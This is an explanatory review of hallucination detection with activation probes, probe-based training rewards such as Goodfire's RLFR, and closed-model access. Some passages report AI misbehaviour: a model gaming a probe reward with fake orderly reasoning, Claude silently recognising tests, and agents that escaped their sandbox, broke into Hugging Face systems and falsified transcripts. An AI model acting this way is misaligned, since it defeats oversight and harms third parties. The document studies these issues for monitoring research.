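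To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, a public database. They blocked the attention heads from reading the person's name and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If a wrong answer depended on the name more than correct answers did on average, they classed it as based on an association. Llama gave 1,406 such answers and 7,381 other wrong ones. The table shows how well several detectors separated each kind of error from correct answers.

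| Detector | Llama, other errors | Llama, association errors | Mistral, other errors | Mistral, association errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 |

Every method did much worse on errors based on associations. The probe on hidden states still beat sampling, but only by 0.07 for Llama and 0.01 for Mistral, and it had been trained on 2,000 labelled answers. Its lead was larger on the errors that sampling already caught fairly well, though white-box access should be most useful where the samples agree on a wrong answer.

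These errors are also more common on the subjects people ask about most. About 30% of Llama's wrong answers about the people with the most Wikipedia views came from an association, compared with about 1% for those with the fewest.

The division between the two kinds of error isn't sharp. The cut-off is how much correct answers depend on the name on average, so many correct answers probably fall below it. The method also uses the model's internals to define the categories, so it is less surprising that their hidden states differ. The researchers partly addressed this by disturbing other parts of the network, and the association errors again behaved like correct answers. The questions are short and only about people, so the result might not hold for long answers.

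Orgad and colleagues found something similar with a different method. They drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and grouped the questions by the pattern of errors. A probe recognised questions on which the model gave many different answers with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90. The AUROC was only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model kept repeating the same wrong answer.

### Medicine, law, languages and reasoning

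The results for medicine are good where researchers trained the probe on medical data. ReXTrust, one such probe, scored 0.80 to 0.93 on the five models in *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*. In one case, a model with 32 billion parameters was given an image of the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins, and answered "colon" in eight of ten samples. SelfCheckGPT gave this error a score of only 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. But ReXTrust was trained on up to 2,400 labelled answers per model, about other images from the same collection, so its results don't show whether a probe trained on trivia would work in medicine.

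Detectors have done worse on law. On the legal questions in *PARALLAX*, SAPLMA scored 0.48 and DRIFT 0.53, even though both were trained on that dataset. It contains only 499 answers, so a lack of training data may partly explain the poor scores.

There is little evidence on languages other than English. *PARALLAX* covers only English. In OpenHalDet's multilingual reading task, the best text-only method slightly beat the best white-box one on Llama 3.1 8B. OpenHalDet trained its probes on the same multilingual data, so this result doesn't show how well a probe trained in English would work in Spanish.

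Probes still seem to work on reasoning tasks as long as they can train on them. Orgad and colleagues' probe scored 0.95 on mathematics with Llama 3 8B Instruct, while the best measure based on the model's outputs scored 0.89. *PARALLAX* includes two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. On HaluBench, SAPLMA scored 0.79 with the 7-billion-parameter model, its lowest result on any of the 12 models, and 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter model.

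Which internal signal works best also depends on the task. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of a model's attention goes to earlier text. In summaries of news articles, this share was lower when the model hallucinated, perhaps because it had stopped drawing on the article. On HaluEval's factual questions, the share was about the same for true and false answers. The spread of attention was a more useful signal there, because attention was less focused for false answers.

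### Do black-box methods degrade less?

Sampling has an advantage in a new domain because it isn't trained on labelled answers, so it can't learn the wrong pattern from them. SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy use the same procedure on legal questions as on trivia, but their accuracy still varies with the model and the type of error. In the endoscopy study, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.76 on one model and 0.43 on another. In Cheang and colleagues' experiment, the score for agreement among samples fell from 0.84 to 0.62 on errors based on associations.

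A probe mostly loses its lead over untrained methods when it is applied to a different kind of task without retraining. In *PARALLAX*, transferred probes averaged 0.50, while SelfCheckGPT, a black-box method, scored between 0.43 and 0.56 on the six datasets, so neither would have been much use. A probe can keep a good part of its accuracy if only the subject changes and the task stays similar, as from trivia to biomedical questions.

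A text-only detector trained on labels may lose accuracy in a new domain too, since it can learn patterns specific to one dataset just as a probe can. A developer with the weights can address this by labelling some of the model's own answers in the new domain and retraining. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that SAPLMA and DRIFT came close to their best scores on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled examples. A developer who can't get that many has no good way to tell in advance whether an old probe will still work or will rank answers backwards, as three probes did on HaluBench.

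## What is gained when internal signals are used to correct or train the model?

When a probe flags a false claim, a program can show the claim to the model and ask it to reconsider. A developer can also use probe scores in training, so that the model learns to write text that scores well. Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire did both with Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight chat model from Google (*Features as Rewards*, 2026). Their full system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but only a small part of that reduction came from the trained model itself.

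### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers easily. Checking a historical claim may take a web search, and training needs millions of checks. Prasad and colleagues therefore had a stronger model check a limited number of claims, trained probes to predict its verdicts from Gemma's activations, and used the predictions as rewards. They call this reinforcement learning from feature rewards, or RLFR.

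To produce training data for the probes, Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers to prompts from LongFact++, Obeso and colleagues' set of fact-heavy prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, extracted about 5 million claims from the answers and checked them with web search. It judged 65% supported and 23% false, and lacked the information to decide on the rest. Gemma then reconsidered the false claims, and Gemini graded about 660,000 of its attempts. Before training, Gemma maintained that about 40% of the false claims were true. Only 15% of its corrections were right, compared with 69% of its retractions.

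Each round of training then has five steps:

1. The model in training writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the answers. One probe on the copy's activations finds the factual claims, such as names, dates and citations. A second estimates the probability that each claim is false, and flags those at 0.7 or above.
3. The model has to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and writes a short passage to do so. It makes 32 attempts per claim.
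4. The frozen copy reads the attempts. A third probe scores the corrections and a fourth scores the retractions. The copy also judges, in words, whether each attempt is readable and specific.
5. Training makes the attempts that scored above their group's average more likely, and the others less likely.

Suppose a group had only four attempts, with rewards of 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, so training would favour the first two by 0.4 and 0.1 and discourage the others by 0.2 and 0.3.

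A model could collect easy rewards by retracting everything, since admitting doubt takes less knowledge than supplying the right fact. The reward for a retraction is therefore

0.65 × (*p* − λ),

where *p* is the probability of success according to the retraction probe, and λ is a penalty that grows while retractions make up more than 40% of the attempts. (The term in brackets always stays between 0.1 and 0.95.) With *p* = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, a retraction earns 0.52. A specific correction with a probability of only 0.6 earns 0.60, so the model does better by correcting what it can.

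The probes stay in use after training. When they flag a claim, the program samples 32 attempts from the trained model, identifies the most common action among them, and inserts the highest-scoring attempt that takes that action into the answer. The model then continues writing. In one example the researchers picked out, the model called Babe Ruth a 12-time World Series champion, then added "actually, let me check that" and gave the correct number, seven.

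### Where the 58% comes from

The original model made roughly 64 claims per answer, of which about 17 or 18 were false. For every 100 false claims it made, the full system left 42. Of the 58 eliminated, 10 disappeared because the trained model made fewer mistakes to begin with, and 35 because the corrections stayed in the text and changed what the model wrote next. The corrections and retractions directly removed the other 13.

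The next table compares this with simpler systems. The numbers are percentage points of the original model's false claims.

| System | Fewer errors from the model itself | Effect of corrections on later text | Claims corrected or retracted | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model with monitor | 0 | about 25 | about 6 | about 31 |
| Model fine-tuned on the graded attempts, with monitor | about 0 | 33 | 8 | 39 |
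| RLFR model, corrections kept out of the text | 10 | 0 | about 21 | 31 |
| RLFR model with monitor, best of 32 attempts | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58 |

More than half of the total reduction therefore came from a monitor and a request to reconsider, without training the model. In every system that leaves corrections in, the largest part of the reduction comes from their effect on later text. Goodfire's *Features as Rewards* blog post suggests two reasons for this effect. An early correction stops the model from building further claims on a mistake, and seeing its own corrections may make the model more careful in general. Flags from any good detector, even one that uses only text, could in principle produce this effect, but the researchers tested it only with probes.

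Some of the effect on later text may come from the model making fewer claims. With corrections in the text, the answers contained 59.1 claims on average, compared with 63.6 from the original model. Thirty-five points amount to about six false claims per answer, so a drop of 4.5 claims could explain much of the effect if most of the missing claims would have been false. Fewer claims don't explain the 10-point improvement in the model itself, because without corrections the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, almost as many as the original.

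### What happens to a flagged claim

When corrections stayed in the text, 85% of the claims the monitor flagged were false (its precision), and it caught 56% of the false claims (its recall). The trained model then corrected 22% of the false claims the monitor caught, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled 42%.

These figures explain why the corrections add only 13 points. Of 100 original false claims, 55 remain after the other two effects. The monitor catches 31 of them, and the model resolves 18. But the monitor also flags about five true claims, and the full results show that the trained model almost never keeps a true claim once the monitor flags it. Subtracting these five from the 18 leaves 13. The model wrongly withdraws or replaces about one true claim per answer. This is a predictable result of the training, which rewarded corrections and retractions but not keeping a claim. It also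 means that the model does little to judge whether the monitor is right.

A claim that Gemini graded as fixed doesn't always give the reader a new fact. In one randomly selected example, the model had cited an invented 2010 study on cancer cells, and its correction said only that numerous studies support the general idea. Such a correction removes a falsehood, much as abstention does. Retractions can also remove true information. The model had invented details about *Eisner v. Macomber*, a real US Supreme Court case on taxing stock dividends, and then retracted the case itself as apparently nonexistent. In about 3% of answers, a bad correction disrupted the rest of the text. After the model wrongly said it knew of no case called *Silverthorne Lumber Co. v. United States*, it kept discussing the case and retracting what it had just written.

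The training did little measurable harm elsewhere. On nine of ten general benchmarks, the trained model scored within one point of the original. On the tenth, MMLU, it fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. Some of these benchmarks are weak checks because the original model scored far below its published results in the researchers' setup. On one mathematics test, it scored 23% instead of 84%. In a blind comparison of about 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini chose the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time.

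### What access to the activations paid for

A black-box alternative to using probes is to have Gemma judge its own corrections in words. Prasad and colleagues compared the two methods on 256 attempts per flagged claim, all from the untrained model. The system resolved 34.5% of the false claims it had caught when the probes chose the best attempt, and 21.8% when Gemma chose by rating each attempt from 1 to 10. The main text puts this gap at nearly 15 points, but the detailed results give 12.6. When Gemma did the choosing, more attempts improved the results only slightly. In an earlier version of the project, the researchers used Gemma's ratings as the training reward, and the model became less factual.

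Like many comparisons between probes and sampling, this one is flawed because the probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of grades and the self-judge on none. The fine-tuned model in the table above, which was trained on the same grades but without a probe as a reward, reached a 39% reduction with the monitor. That is more than 15 points below the RLFR model under comparable conditions. But reinforcement learning also trained the RLFR model on about 12 million of its own attempts, so the gap doesn't show how much reading activations helped. A better test would train a text-only reward model on Gemini's grades and use it in place of the probes. Prasad and colleagues argue that such a model could learn more misleading shortcuts than a small probe can, but they didn't run the comparison.

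The other alternative is to use Gemini with web search as the judge throughout. By this study's measure, it could hardly do worse than the probes, because they were trained to imitate it. But at $35 per thousand searches, judging every attempt in the first 300 training steps would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes' computation. The claim that probes are 90 times cheaper per attempt comes from this comparison, which leaves out the cost of the grades used to train them. At one search each, 660,000 grades would cost about $23,000, making the probes only about 13 times cheaper over those 300 steps. The saving would grow with longer training, since the grades are a one-time expense.

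So access to activations mainly made supervision cheaper. Gemini and the web supplied the information about what was true, and the probes applied it to many more attempts than Gemini could have checked for the same money. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) takes the same approach to detection. It labels answers by comparing them with references and consulting a second model, then trains probes to predict the labels from activations alone, so the finished detector needs neither the references nor the second model.

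Rewards for factuality can be computed without using the model's internals. *KnowRL* (2025) splits a model's written reasoning into single facts, checks each against a knowledge base, and rewards the model for each supported fact. Querying a knowledge base takes little compute, but this method can reward only facts that the knowledge base contains, while a probe can score any claim.

### One grader and one model

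Gemini 2.5 Pro both labelled the training data and graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If it tends to reject true claims about obscure people because the web has little on them, the probes will learn to flag such claims, the model will learn to withdraw them, and Gemini will count each withdrawal as a success. The researchers limited this risk by checking each claim twice and setting aside those with conflicting verdicts. They also reviewed more than 500 examples by hand but give no error rate. In Obeso and colleagues' similar procedure, a human agreed with the automatic labels 84% of the time. Errors at that rate wouldn't erase a 58% reduction, but a different grader might well find a larger or smaller one.

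The experiment also covers only one model, and its 999 test prompts come from the same collection as the training prompts. Both sets include requests for biographies, medical and legal information, and citations. Probes often fail on unfamiliar kinds of questions, so the monitor could lose much of its accuracy on them, and both the corrections and their effect on later text depend on that accuracy.

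### Could the model learn to satisfy the probe?

Training against a probe can go wrong in two ways. The model might find wording that scores well without being true, or it might change its activations so that the probe no longer works, and the developer would also lose a tool for monitoring the model. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the second danger. Critics call this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". In the standard example, a developer penalises a model for signs of bad thoughts, and the model learns to have the same thoughts in a form the detector misses.

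Prasad and colleagues guarded against this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the model. The reward therefore depended only on the text that the model in training produced, not on its own activations. After training, they used the same probes on the trained model's activations to choose among 32 attempts. The chosen attempts were right about as often as those chosen using the frozen copy's activations, which is good evidence that training left the relevant activations intact.

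The check doesn't rule out misleading wording, since both versions of the model would read the same text. Gemini's grades are better evidence on that point, because the share of claims it judged properly corrected and retracted rose during training along with the rewards. If the model had only been exploiting the probes, those grades should have stalled or fallen. The researchers accept that longer training could change this.

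Using an internal signal as the training reward can make a model less accurate. In a Stanford student project, *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a puzzle that requires combining a few numbers to reach a target. A linear probe recognised correct solutions with an AUROC of 0.98. When they used the probe's score as the only reward, the average score rose from 0.45 to 0.99, while the model's accuracy fell from 57% to 32%.

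In a second run, which started from a weaker version of the model, the researchers could see that the model had learned to imitate the appearance of orderly reasoning. It did so because correct solutions in the probe's training data tended to come with such reasoning. Every response contained several stock features such as "step by step", compared with 15% of responses from a normally trained model. In one response, the model gave (62 − 58) × (89 − 68) as a way to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, but the expression equals 84.

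The same probe worked well when it was used only to choose among finished answers. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55% to 67%. Training also stayed stable when Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the probe's score by the result of an exact check, because wrong solutions then received almost no reward. This is harder to do for factual claims, where the exact check is the step that takes the most resources.

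Several differences could explain why Gemma avoided this failure. After each round, Yeung and Ramaswamy updated the copy of the model that computed the rewards to the latest version, while Goodfire kept its copy fixed. Goodfire also required attempts to be readable and specific, and used a much larger model. No experiment has separated these causes. Prasad and colleagues suggest consulting a more expensive judge whenever a probe's confidence is low, but this wouldn't have caught the failure on the number puzzles, where the probe rated wrong answers as almost certainly correct. Checking a random sample of high-scoring answers would have caught it.

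Two smaller tests also gave mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Reward Signal for RL*, a LessWrong post, reports 76% accuracy on 100 held-out mathematics questions after training with a reward based on sparse autoencoder features, compared with 74% after ordinary training. With a reward based on a single activation direction, accuracy was 11 points lower than with the feature-based reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot controller that picked the actions with the highest feature scores. It completed one of four tasks, no better than picking actions at random, while the unmodified controller completed all four. Both tests are too small to rank the methods, but they confirm that a signal can predict success and still be a poor target for optimization.

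### Follow-ups in 2026

Later work has applied internal rewards to other problems instead of repeating the Gemma experiment. Goodfire's own follow-up, by Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, uses internal signals to stop a model from learning unwanted habits from its training data. It changes the reward to

new reward = old reward − λ × (strength of the habit in the activations),

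where λ sets the size of the penalty. The researchers deliberately taught Llama 3.1 8B five traits, including overconfidence, and this correction greatly reduced them. So did a method that reads no activations, in which the developer adds a prompt asking for the unwanted trait during training and removes it afterwards. The model then tends to treat the trait as a response to the prompt, not as a general habit. For this purpose, reading activations was one workable option among several.

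Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, come closer to factuality. Their system answers questions from supplied documents with three specialised versions of one model, which clarify the question, select passages and write the answer. All three learn from the reward

α × F1 − λ × *H*,

where F1 measures overlap with the correct answer, α and λ set the balance, and *H* is the risk of hallucination according to a small classifier. The classifier reads the lengths of the attention heads' output vectors, and the researchers trained it once on TruthfulQA's true and false answers.

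On RAGTruth, Jia and colleagues' system had a lower share of answers with unsupported claims than the best earlier system for all three models they tested. The share fell from 32.0% to 21.2% for Qwen3 8B, from 30.3% to 24.7% for Llama 3 8B, and from 31.0% to 27.7% for Llama 2 13B. These results are surprising, because probes trained on TruthfulQA's ready-made answers have transferred poorly to other datasets and to text that models write themselves. This classifier wasn't especially accurate even on TruthfulQA, where its AUROC was 0.76. Removing it from the reward lowered the average F1 by 2.6 points, so it seems to have helped the system give correct answers. Jia and colleagues don't report how often answers had unsupported claims without it, so other differences from the earlier system may account for much of the drop.

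## Can users of a closed model get some of the same benefits?

Goodfire was able to train Gemma against probes because Google publishes Gemma's weights. A customer of GPT-6 or Claude can't attach a probe to the model, steer it or retrain it in this way. Customers can still get some of the same information from the token probabilities that a few interfaces return, or by running the closed model's answers through an open model. The provider can also inspect its own model or let an outside auditor do it.

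### Token probabilities

When an interface returns token probabilities, they are the partial substitute for activations that takes the least compute. In OpenHalDet, the best method that used them closed a little under half of the gap between text-only sampling and the best probe. But the strongest closed models often don't return these probabilities.

OpenAI's API reference still lists token probabilities among the extra outputs a developer can request. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide to the model family up to version 6.1, tells developers not to request them unless they have switched off the model's reasoning. Developers can't switch off reasoning in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, traces the restriction to o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model.

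Google went from offering token probabilities to withholding them on newer models within about a year. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced that developers could see the probability of each token Gemini chose and of its top alternatives. Later, a user on Google's developer forum asked *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* because requests that had worked until that day failed with an error. Another user, J_Kvt, reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that those two models returned no probabilities but the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A third thread, *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, reports that Google's newer interface lacks the settings for requesting them.

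Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface through which Claude accepts requests written for OpenAI's models. The interface ignores the settings for token probabilities, and it ignores most unsupported settings without an error message. A company whose hallucination detector uses token probabilities could therefore lose them without warning when it moves its software from GPT to Claude.

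| Provider | Models | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro, 3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash | No, according to users |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, according to a user |
| Anthropic | Claude, through the OpenAI-compatible interface | No |

Token probabilities would probably reveal less about a reasoning model, even if providers restored them. Once the model has written in its reasoning that Elkie Brooks first sang a song, the final answer only repeats her name, which gets a probability near 1 whether or not it is right. Any uncertainty would show up earlier, in reasoning that the user often can't see.

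The same interfaces also restrict sampling. With reasoning on, OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't accept a temperature setting, so users can't raise it to make the answers vary more. Claude's compatible interface caps the temperature at 1 and returns one answer per request. Users can still sample under these limits, but they can't tune sampling as freely as researchers did in the experiments on open models.

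### An open model as the reader

A user can also give the closed model's answer to an open model and probe the open model's activations. O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, call the open model an observer. Their method checks a sentence against a source document:

1. Join the document and the sentence into one text.
2. Run the observer over this text once. It reads but writes nothing.
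3. Record its hidden state at the last token, usually the full stop. By that point its attention heads have been able to draw on the whole text.
4. Apply a logistic regression, trained on labelled examples, to estimate the probability that the document doesn't support the sentence.

The observers were Google's open Gemma 2 models, and closed OpenAI models wrote the sentences. For each article in two sets of news articles, GPT-4.1-mini wrote a sentence that either kept to the article or included an invented detail. For a third set, ContraTales, o4-mini wrote endings to short stories, and some endings contradicted the story. In one, a man who has been bald for years goes for a haircut.

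O'Neill and colleagues measured accuracy by F1, which here balances false alarms against missed errors. The probe scored 0.97 and 0.99 on the two sets of news articles. The best alternative, Lookback Lens, which measures how much attention goes to the source document, scored 5 to 8 points lower. A probe trained on one news set worked almost as well on the other, while the score for a measure of shared wording fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

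The stories were much harder. With the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the probe scored 0.75, compared with 0.66 for shared wording and 0.48 for Lookback Lens. If half the endings were false, flagging every ending as false would score 0.67, so 0.75 is modest. With the 27-billion-parameter Gemma, the probe reached 0.84.

The 9-billion-parameter model reached 0.89 after the researchers trained it further on 1,000 correct story endings. They present this as a way to adapt an observer to a new field without labelling more errors. But ContraTales has only 2,000 examples. If half of them are correct, the 1,000 endings would include every correct ending in the probe's test set, and the score might reflect the observer's training on those endings.

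The news scores probably overstate how well the probe would work in ordinary use. OpenAI's model invented details because the prompt told it to, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that such sentences may contain patterns that natural errors lack. The probe may also partly measure repetition. When they ran it on a million passages of ordinary text, the passages it scored as least suspicious were full of repeated phrases. Steering Gemma 2B with the same kind of direction also increased repetition. At the strongest setting against hallucination, the repetition rate rose to 84%, and 35% of the summaries still contained unsupported content. Rewarding repetition works well for summaries, where restating the article is usually safe, but it helps less when a story ending reuses familiar words to say something impossible.

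The study also didn't test the alternative most users would try first, which is prompting a strong model to say whether the document supports the sentence. In the SemEval comparison, a prompted GPT-4o easily beat a hidden-state classifier, and on RAGTruth a small text classifier came close to the probes on open readers. Probing a reader's activations works across models, but so far it has been at best slightly better than using a well-trained text detector.

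### What the reader can't recover

Belikova and Rykov sort detectors by whether a separate open model, which they call an inspector, can stand in for the model that wrote the answer. Using an inspector mainly loses information about the original model's own uncertainty.

| Signal | Can an inspector model supply it? |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities, semantic entropy, self-evaluation, confidence from attention | No |
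| Probes trained to predict semantic entropy | Partly |
| Probes on hidden states or attention patterns, truthful directions | Yes |
| Geometry of the hidden states, such as how far they lie from familiar examples | Yes |

The first row depends on what the writer would have generated, or how much probability it gave its answer. An inspector also has token probabilities, but they measure how predictable another model's text is to the inspector. Belikova and Rykov warn that even where an inspector can be used, its signal is different and researchers should report it as such.

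Suppose a large closed model correctly cites an obscure court case that appeared many times in its training data. A smaller model that reads the output may flag the citation as unfamiliar if the case wasn't in its own training data. If the closed model instead guesses a plausible birth year, the smaller model has no way to detect the guess. The problem is smaller for summaries and answers based on documents, because the smaller model also receives the evidence. O'Neill and colleagues tested only cases where the evidence was provided, so their results don't show that a smaller model can check facts the closed model recalls from memory.

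Obeso and colleagues' probes lost little accuracy when the open model reading the text had not written it, and larger reading models did better. For a user of a closed model, the reading model's knowledge therefore matters more than access to the closed model's internals. The user can also keep the same probe when the provider updates the closed model, but would need to test it again because the updated model may make different errors.

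A reader can't steer the closed model, but a program can pass the reader's warnings to it. In Goodfire's experiment, flagging claims and asking Gemma to reconsider them removed about 31% of its false claims before any training. A closed model could respond to the same kind of request, but a similar reduction isn't guaranteed. The reader would have to be as accurate as Goodfire's monitor, which read Gemma's own activations.

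### Hosted access to open models

Running a reader can take more graphics memory than most personal computers have. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of a model with 27 billion parameters fill about 54 gigabytes. Hosted services can remove this obstacle by running the model and showing its activations, or something computed from them, in a browser.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give an example for Alibaba's open model Qwen3.6-27B. Their demo runs on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of language models, and uses a tool called the J++ lens to show which concepts the model represents in its middle layers. The original J-lens has one matrix per layer, computed by averaging how small changes to the activations affect the model's later computation. Some positions in the text add a lot of noise to this average, so the J++ lens groups similar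 activations, computes a matrix for each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor results.

Such a demo lets someone without special equipment look for the intermediate steps behind an answer, such as a country the model has to identify before naming its capital. To get a probability that the answer is false, someone would still have to label answers and train a probe. A host also can't offer such a demo for GPT-6 or Claude unless the developer provides the weights.

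### What providers inspect themselves

The developers of closed models have full access to them, and some use it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which penalizes descriptions that omit something important.

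During the audit, these descriptions indicated that Claude had recognized some situations as tests without saying so in its text. The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. A customer who could read only the conversations would not have had these descriptions to check.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) explains why Anthropic wants more of this monitoring. Developers have relied heavily on reading models' outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that developers urgently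 need better methods for inspecting activations and need to use them.

Lindsey is concerned with misaligned behaviour, such as attempts to cover up a forbidden action, but the argument partly applies to factual errors. If a model settles on a wrong date before it writes anything, its written reasoning may contain no sign of the mistake. Even when the reasoning is written out, customers see less of it than the model's developer does. Claude's OpenAI-compatible interface doesn't return it, and Anthropic's own interface offers summaries. OpenAI lets customers store an encrypted copy and send it back with the next request, but they can't read it.

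Other work on internal monitoring also focuses on behaviour. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* describes probes that detect misuse at almost no extra cost, while a second language model used as the monitor could double the cost of each reply. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect when a model cheats on a task to earn a reward. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in good results. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

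A probe that detects misuse or cheating can't be used to check whether a birth date is right. Google DeepMind tested steering, which changes a model's internals, as a way to make the closed model Gemini 1.5 more truthful, but it ended the project after prompting performed as well. A provider could still run a factuality probe on every answer, or use one in training, without telling its customers. It could also sell them the probe's score. The extra outputs listed in OpenAI's API reference include search sources, code results and encrypted reasoning, but no measure of reliability computed from activations.

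Such a score would give customers most of the benefit of a detector on the model's activations without the provider releasing the weights. Customers would still need to know how the provider had trained the probe, because a score that worked on trivia might be useless for contracts, and they couldn't retrain the probe without access to the activations. They could, however, check the score against a few hundred labelled answers from their own work.

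### Access for outside auditors

An auditor can examine a closed model more deeply than its customers can, if the provider agrees or the law requires it. Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with the weights and activations can search for failures more efficiently than with queries alone, study what causes them, and fine-tune the model to find hidden abilities. They also recommend giving auditors documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests.

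Developers worry that auditors could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues discuss technical, physical and legal safeguards against this. For example, auditors could run their tools through a restricted interface or work at the developer's offices, under contracts that penalise leaks.

Working on site doesn't by itself give auditors access to activations, as an investigation at OpenAI illustrates. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity test escaped their restricted environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post, describes how the research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. METR found that the agents had looked for ways to falsify their transcripts, and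 that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsified passages.

METR couldn't send new queries to the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability". Henry infers that nobody read the model's internals, which is plausible, though METR could also have left out work that it didn't do itself. Henry also accepts that the available tools might not have helped much. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a turn towards practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), it wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours".

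An audit of factuality would be much simpler than reconstructing that break-in. The auditor could bring several thousand questions with known answers, have the provider record the closed model's activations at a few layers, and train a probe on part of the data. Comparing the probe with sampling and with a text classifier trained on the same labels would show how much the activations add. The provider could keep the weights and activations on its own computers and release only the scores. Outsiders don't have this measurement for GPT-6 or Claude, and results from open models may not apply to those two.

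"Closed" describes what the customer can see. The provider of a closed model may inspect its activations closely, which a company that downloads an open model may never do. Customers of a closed model have to trust the provider to look for false answers as well as misuse, to test its detectors on questions like theirs, and to act on warnings even when that makes the answer less impressive. Published audits could support some of this trust. Without them, customers can still measure how often the model is wrong on their own questions, but they can't tell whether the provider's monitors had flagged the errors that reached them.

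## Is a smaller model that can be inspected safer than a stronger closed one?

A company that doesn't want to depend on a provider's monitors can download an open-weight model and train a probe on it. The open models that run on modest hardware know less than GPT-6 or Claude, so they give more false answers. The company might accept the extra errors because the probe would flag many of the false answers, while providers of closed models don't offer their customers such a warning.

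If "safer" means that fewer false answers reach the user, the argument for the smaller model has three premises:

1. Reading a model's activations reveals errors that its outputs hide.
2. The user can act on the warning, for instance by withholding the answer or looking up the fact.
3. The errors prevented in this way outnumber the extra errors that the smaller model makes.

Tests on open models partly support the first premise. In OpenHalDet, the best probe beat the best text-only sampling method by 0.10 in AUROC, though an unknown part of that lead came from labelled training data.

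Whether the second premise holds depends on the setting. A hospital pharmacist can look up a flagged dose, but an app that answers thousands of people a minute may only be able to withhold the answer. The small model is a poor source of corrections. Even after Goodfire's training, Gemma properly corrected only 22% of the false claims that its monitor caught.

The third premise is a matter of arithmetic, and it is where the argument most often fails.

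### Who argues for inspectable models

The best-known similar argument predates today's chatbots. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should use models that people can read in full. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A few rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS.

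Rudin's argument for readable models supports small open language models less than it may seem to. Rudin denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least on structured data such as criminal records, but small language models are much less accurate than larger ones. An open-weight language model is also a black box in Rudin's sense, because nobody can follow billions of weights by reading them. A probe's score resembles the after-the-fact explanations that Rudin distrusts, since it can be wrong about what the model is doing.

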